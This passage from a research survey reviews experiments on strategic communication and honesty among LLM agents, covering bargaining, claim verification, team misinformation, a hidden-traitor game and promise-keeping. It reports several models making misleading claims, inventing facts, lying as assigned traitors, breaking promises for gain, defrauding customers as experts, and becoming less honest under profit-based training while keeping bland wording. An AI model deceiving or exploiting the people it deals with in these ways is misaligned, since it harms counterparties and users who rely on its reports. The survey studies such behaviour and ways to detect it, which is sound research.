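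Another decoder compared messages by their general meaning and couldn't recover the value of a number. This made the models' ordinary reports look almost like babbling, although a reader could recover the state by looking at the number. A querying agent that summarizes its sources' messages before using them could lose information in the same way.

### People also say and believe too much

People overcommunicate in these games too. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had students play in pairs, with states of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and actions from 1 to 9. The students had the same aims as the players in the budgeting game, and both knew the source's bias. No two students played together more than once.

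| Bias | Correlation of message with state: predicted | Actual | Querying student's payoff: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

With a bias of 4, only babbling is possible in theory, but the messages still carried some information. When a source said "5", for example, the average state was 3.25. The querying students could have used this to do better than guessing. But as in the earlier break-even calculation, they trusted the source too much to benefit from it. They earned 65.8 points, when choosing 5 every time would have earned them 71.6. Students in one session played 31 rounds at this bias and showed no clear sign of learning.

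Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of the students into types. Some sources told the truth. More strategic sources named the action they wanted, which is the best reply to someone who believes everything. Some querying students did believe everything, and more strategic ones subtracted the source's bias. The language models in the budgeting game behaved like the more strategic sources and kept to this strategy far more consistently than people do, though their largest bias was 12% of the scale and the students' was 50%.

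In *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) found the same pattern across the literature. In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers made offers for it. Buyers believed the sellers' optimistic claims and often offered more than the asset was worth, even though the two sides' interests were so far apart that talk should have had no effect. In another experiment, participants who asked for recommendations kept following ones that worked against them, even in the last five of 40 rounds.

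Communicating more than theory predicts can also help both sides. The survey describes a bargaining experiment by Valley and colleagues in which buyers and sellers who could talk achieved larger total gains than are possible in any equilibrium.

### Bargainers whose lies didn't pay

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models play a buyer and a seller haggling over groceries and other cheap goods. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a lower minimum, so both could always gain from a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sent an offer and a message at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers.

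In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, while the other side knew only a range. The uninformed side took most of the gain, although theory predicts that the informed side will. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the table gives the uninformed side's share of the possible gain.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
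| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2.50 for rice and a seller would accept $1.50. An uninformed buyer that captured 70% of the $1.00 gain would pay $1.80. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side moved towards it.

The informed agents tried to mislead. In one trial, a seller that could accept $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called this a fair price. GPT-5.2 scored every conversation for honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, where 2 was neutral. The informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, which means they mostly made misleading claims without lying outright. The uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, so they were somewhat too trusting.

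This credulity didn't stop them from getting the better deal, since an agent can believe the other side's story and still hold out for a good price. The result may not hold for sources that exploit an information advantage more skilfully. The experiment used ten cheap products, each model played against itself, and one of the tested models also served as the judge. Newer models have since replaced all five.

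### Claims that cost money to check

In *Verification Required* (February 2026), Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein let the querying agent check some of the source's claims. The source played a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller with 12 or 24 facts to report, half of them checkable. Each claim slightly reduced the source's payoff, and it received a penalty if a reliable check exposed a lie. The querying agent had to estimate all the facts, including those the source left out, and could make only a few checks.

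Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. Their developers have since replaced all five with newer generations. These are the results for the version with 12 facts.

| Model | Payoff as source | Accuracy as querying agent | Spending on checks | Payoff as querying agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
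| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Mahmud and colleagues describe skill in the two roles as largely inversely related. This fits Kimi, the best source and a poor querying agent, and Gemini, which was the reverse, but not GPT-4.1-mini, which was weak in both. The table also suggests that querying agents did well mostly by spending less. The five models were about equally accurate, and their payoffs were close to their accuracy minus their spending. GPT-4.1-mini did badly because it spent too much on checks.

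GPT-5-mini rejected true claims more often than any other model. Kimi did well with 12 facts by inventing and exaggerating. With 24 facts, its inventions led to more penalties, and Grok overtook it.

The researchers then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok as the source and GPT-5-mini as the querying agent. When they removed the checks and the charge for making claims, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the querying agent automatically learned the truth about every fact that Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing and left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate under automatic checking and least accurate with no checks. Grok moved from lying to selective truth, as theory predicts, without any training in the game.

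Better instructions improved the querying agent's results. The researchers worked out which claims the most successful agents had checked and how much they had spent, then added this to Grok's prompt as advice. With 24 facts, Grok spent 19% less on checks and its payoff rose by 6%, with no loss of accuracy.

### A misleading agent in a team

A team can reach the right answer without noticing that one of its members is a bad source. In October 2026, Wan, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Right Answers, Wrong States* with medical cases and disaster reports. Each agent held part of the information. One agent's part and the team's shared notes both contained plausible but false evidence for a wrong answer.

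The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three versions of Qwen3. On average, the teams answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time. Their final picture of the case scored 43.1% for keeping true facts and removing false ones. In one set of medical cases, teams of GPT-5 agents answered 86% correctly and found the misleading agent 11% of the time. When GPT-5 could check the complete, reliable record, it found the misleading agent 80% of the time.

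Many questions didn't depend on the false facts. In medical cases, these facts appeared in 14–19% of the explanations for correct answers and in 61–72% of those for wrong ones. The researchers took 100 cases where the team had answered correctly but kept some false information, and asked for a full clinical plan instead. In 43, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable record. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agents behind it were reliable.

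Voting did worse than discussion. With GPT-4o, voting gave the right answer in 23% of one set of medical cases and 8% of the other, while ordinary discussion did so in 67% and 63%. The guarantees for majority voting described earlier don't apply here, because they require honest sources that know the answer, and each agent knew only part of it.

A procedure that compared the agents' private evidence before trusting the shared notes worked better. In the same set of cases, it raised GPT-5's success at finding the misleading agent from 11% to 56%, and its correct answers from 86% to 89%. The score also rose from 45% to 61% when several agents were misleading, and from 26% to 50% when the false information was spread across agents. But the misleading agents had only received bad evidence and weren't trying to avoid detection. A source that tried to avoid it would be harder to find.

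Splitting information among GPT-4o agents lowered the accuracy of their answers by 7–12% compared with giving one agent everything, even when all the information was true. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) explain one way this happens. One agent might know which of two connectors a customer ordered, while another knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent honestly reports a 50% chance that the order and delivery match, and combining these reports doesn't show whether they do. The agents can find out by telling each other the connector types.

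In their November 2026 tests, combining probability reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 such cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60. Saying what the question was also helped. When one agent held a long table and could send only a short message, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 questions correctly if the agent without the table first said which entry it needed, and 74 if it didn't. A querying agent should therefore ask for the relevant facts as well as the source's conclusion, even when it doesn't doubt the source's honesty.

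### Hidden deceivers

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) tested how well models lie when told to deceive, not whether they choose to. Ten agents played a game in which three were secretly traitors who knew who the other traitors were. Each night the traitors removed an honest player, and each day everyone talked and voted to remove a suspect. All ten players in a game ran on the same model, and each model played ten games.

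| Model | Honest players' votes that hit a traitor | Traitors who survived |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% |

At the first vote, an honest player faces eight others, three of them traitors. A random vote would pick a traitor 37.5% of the time, and that chance rises as honest players leave. GPT-4o's honest players would therefore have done much better by ignoring the discussion and voting at random.

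Curvo concludes that GPT-4o was both a better liar and more vulnerable to lies, and that models' ability to deceive may grow faster than their ability to detect deception. But every model played only against itself, so it's unclear from the scores whether GPT-4o's traitors were unusually convincing or its honest players unusually gullible. Ten games per model is also a small sample, and all three models are now old. A test of newer models should pair different models as traitors and honest players.

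### Messages about intentions

Agents can also use cheap talk to announce what they will do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds each. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player always earns more by defecting, though both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In half of the runs, each agent sent the other a sentence before choosing.

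The agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, both agents also chose the cooperative action more often, and their average payoffs rose in all four games. The effect varied widely across the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of them and less steady in five, mostly where the prompt described a social or team situation.

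The comparison looks dramatic partly because play without messages was so strange. An agent that picked at random with fixed probabilities would change its action at most half the time. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action every round in 91.5% of its runs, even in a game where one action was always best. Messages may have helped mainly by reducing this constant switching. The other models were Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Newer generations of Qwen and Gemma were in use by the time of the study.

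An agent that plays more steadily may still break its word when it would gain from doing so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

### When training or instructions reward profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain. The reward was the model's share of the gain, with no term for lying. Training it as a seller raised prices and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points on the scale from 0 to 4. With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. Training the model as a buyer lowered prices and reduced its honesty score by about 0.35 points. Each training run took at most a day on eight graphics processors.

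In the example the researchers examined, the model's offers changed but its messages stayed as bland as before. A querying agent that looked only for suspicious wording could miss this. Training also didn't make the model a better judge of others, and the trained buyer became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. When one model trained in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. The experiment used a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models may respond differently.

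Instructions can have a large effect on an agent's honesty without any training. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which an expert both diagnoses a problem and sells the solution, as a car mechanic does. Experts tried to defraud customers when they could, whether they were told to be selfish or given no particular instructions about their goals. Telling them to care about fairness or total welfare almost eliminated dishonesty. But a customer's agent usually can't see an expert's instructions, so it can't tell which kind of expert it is dealing with.

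The customers' agents also ignored how much the expert earned on each service, although they could see it, and bought whenever prices were low enough. If a mechanic makes $50 on a major repair and $10 on a minor one, a customer has more reason to doubt a recommendation of the major repair than if both earned $30. Fraud continued over repeated dealings because the customers' agents didn't punish it. They were also much more willing to enter the market than people in an earlier experiment.

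The budgeting game therefore offers little assurance about sources that earn money from their answers. Its models revealed almost everything, but they lost nothing by being open, and nobody had trained them to profit from the game. A querying agent that relied on their behaviour would subtract 0.12 from each report to recover the state. If the source learned to add 0.24, the agent's estimate would be 0.12 too high on most questions, which is still far better than not asking. But a new source that always wanted the largest possible budget would report 1.00 every time. The agent would then always choose 0.88, for an expected squared error of about 0.23, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the source.
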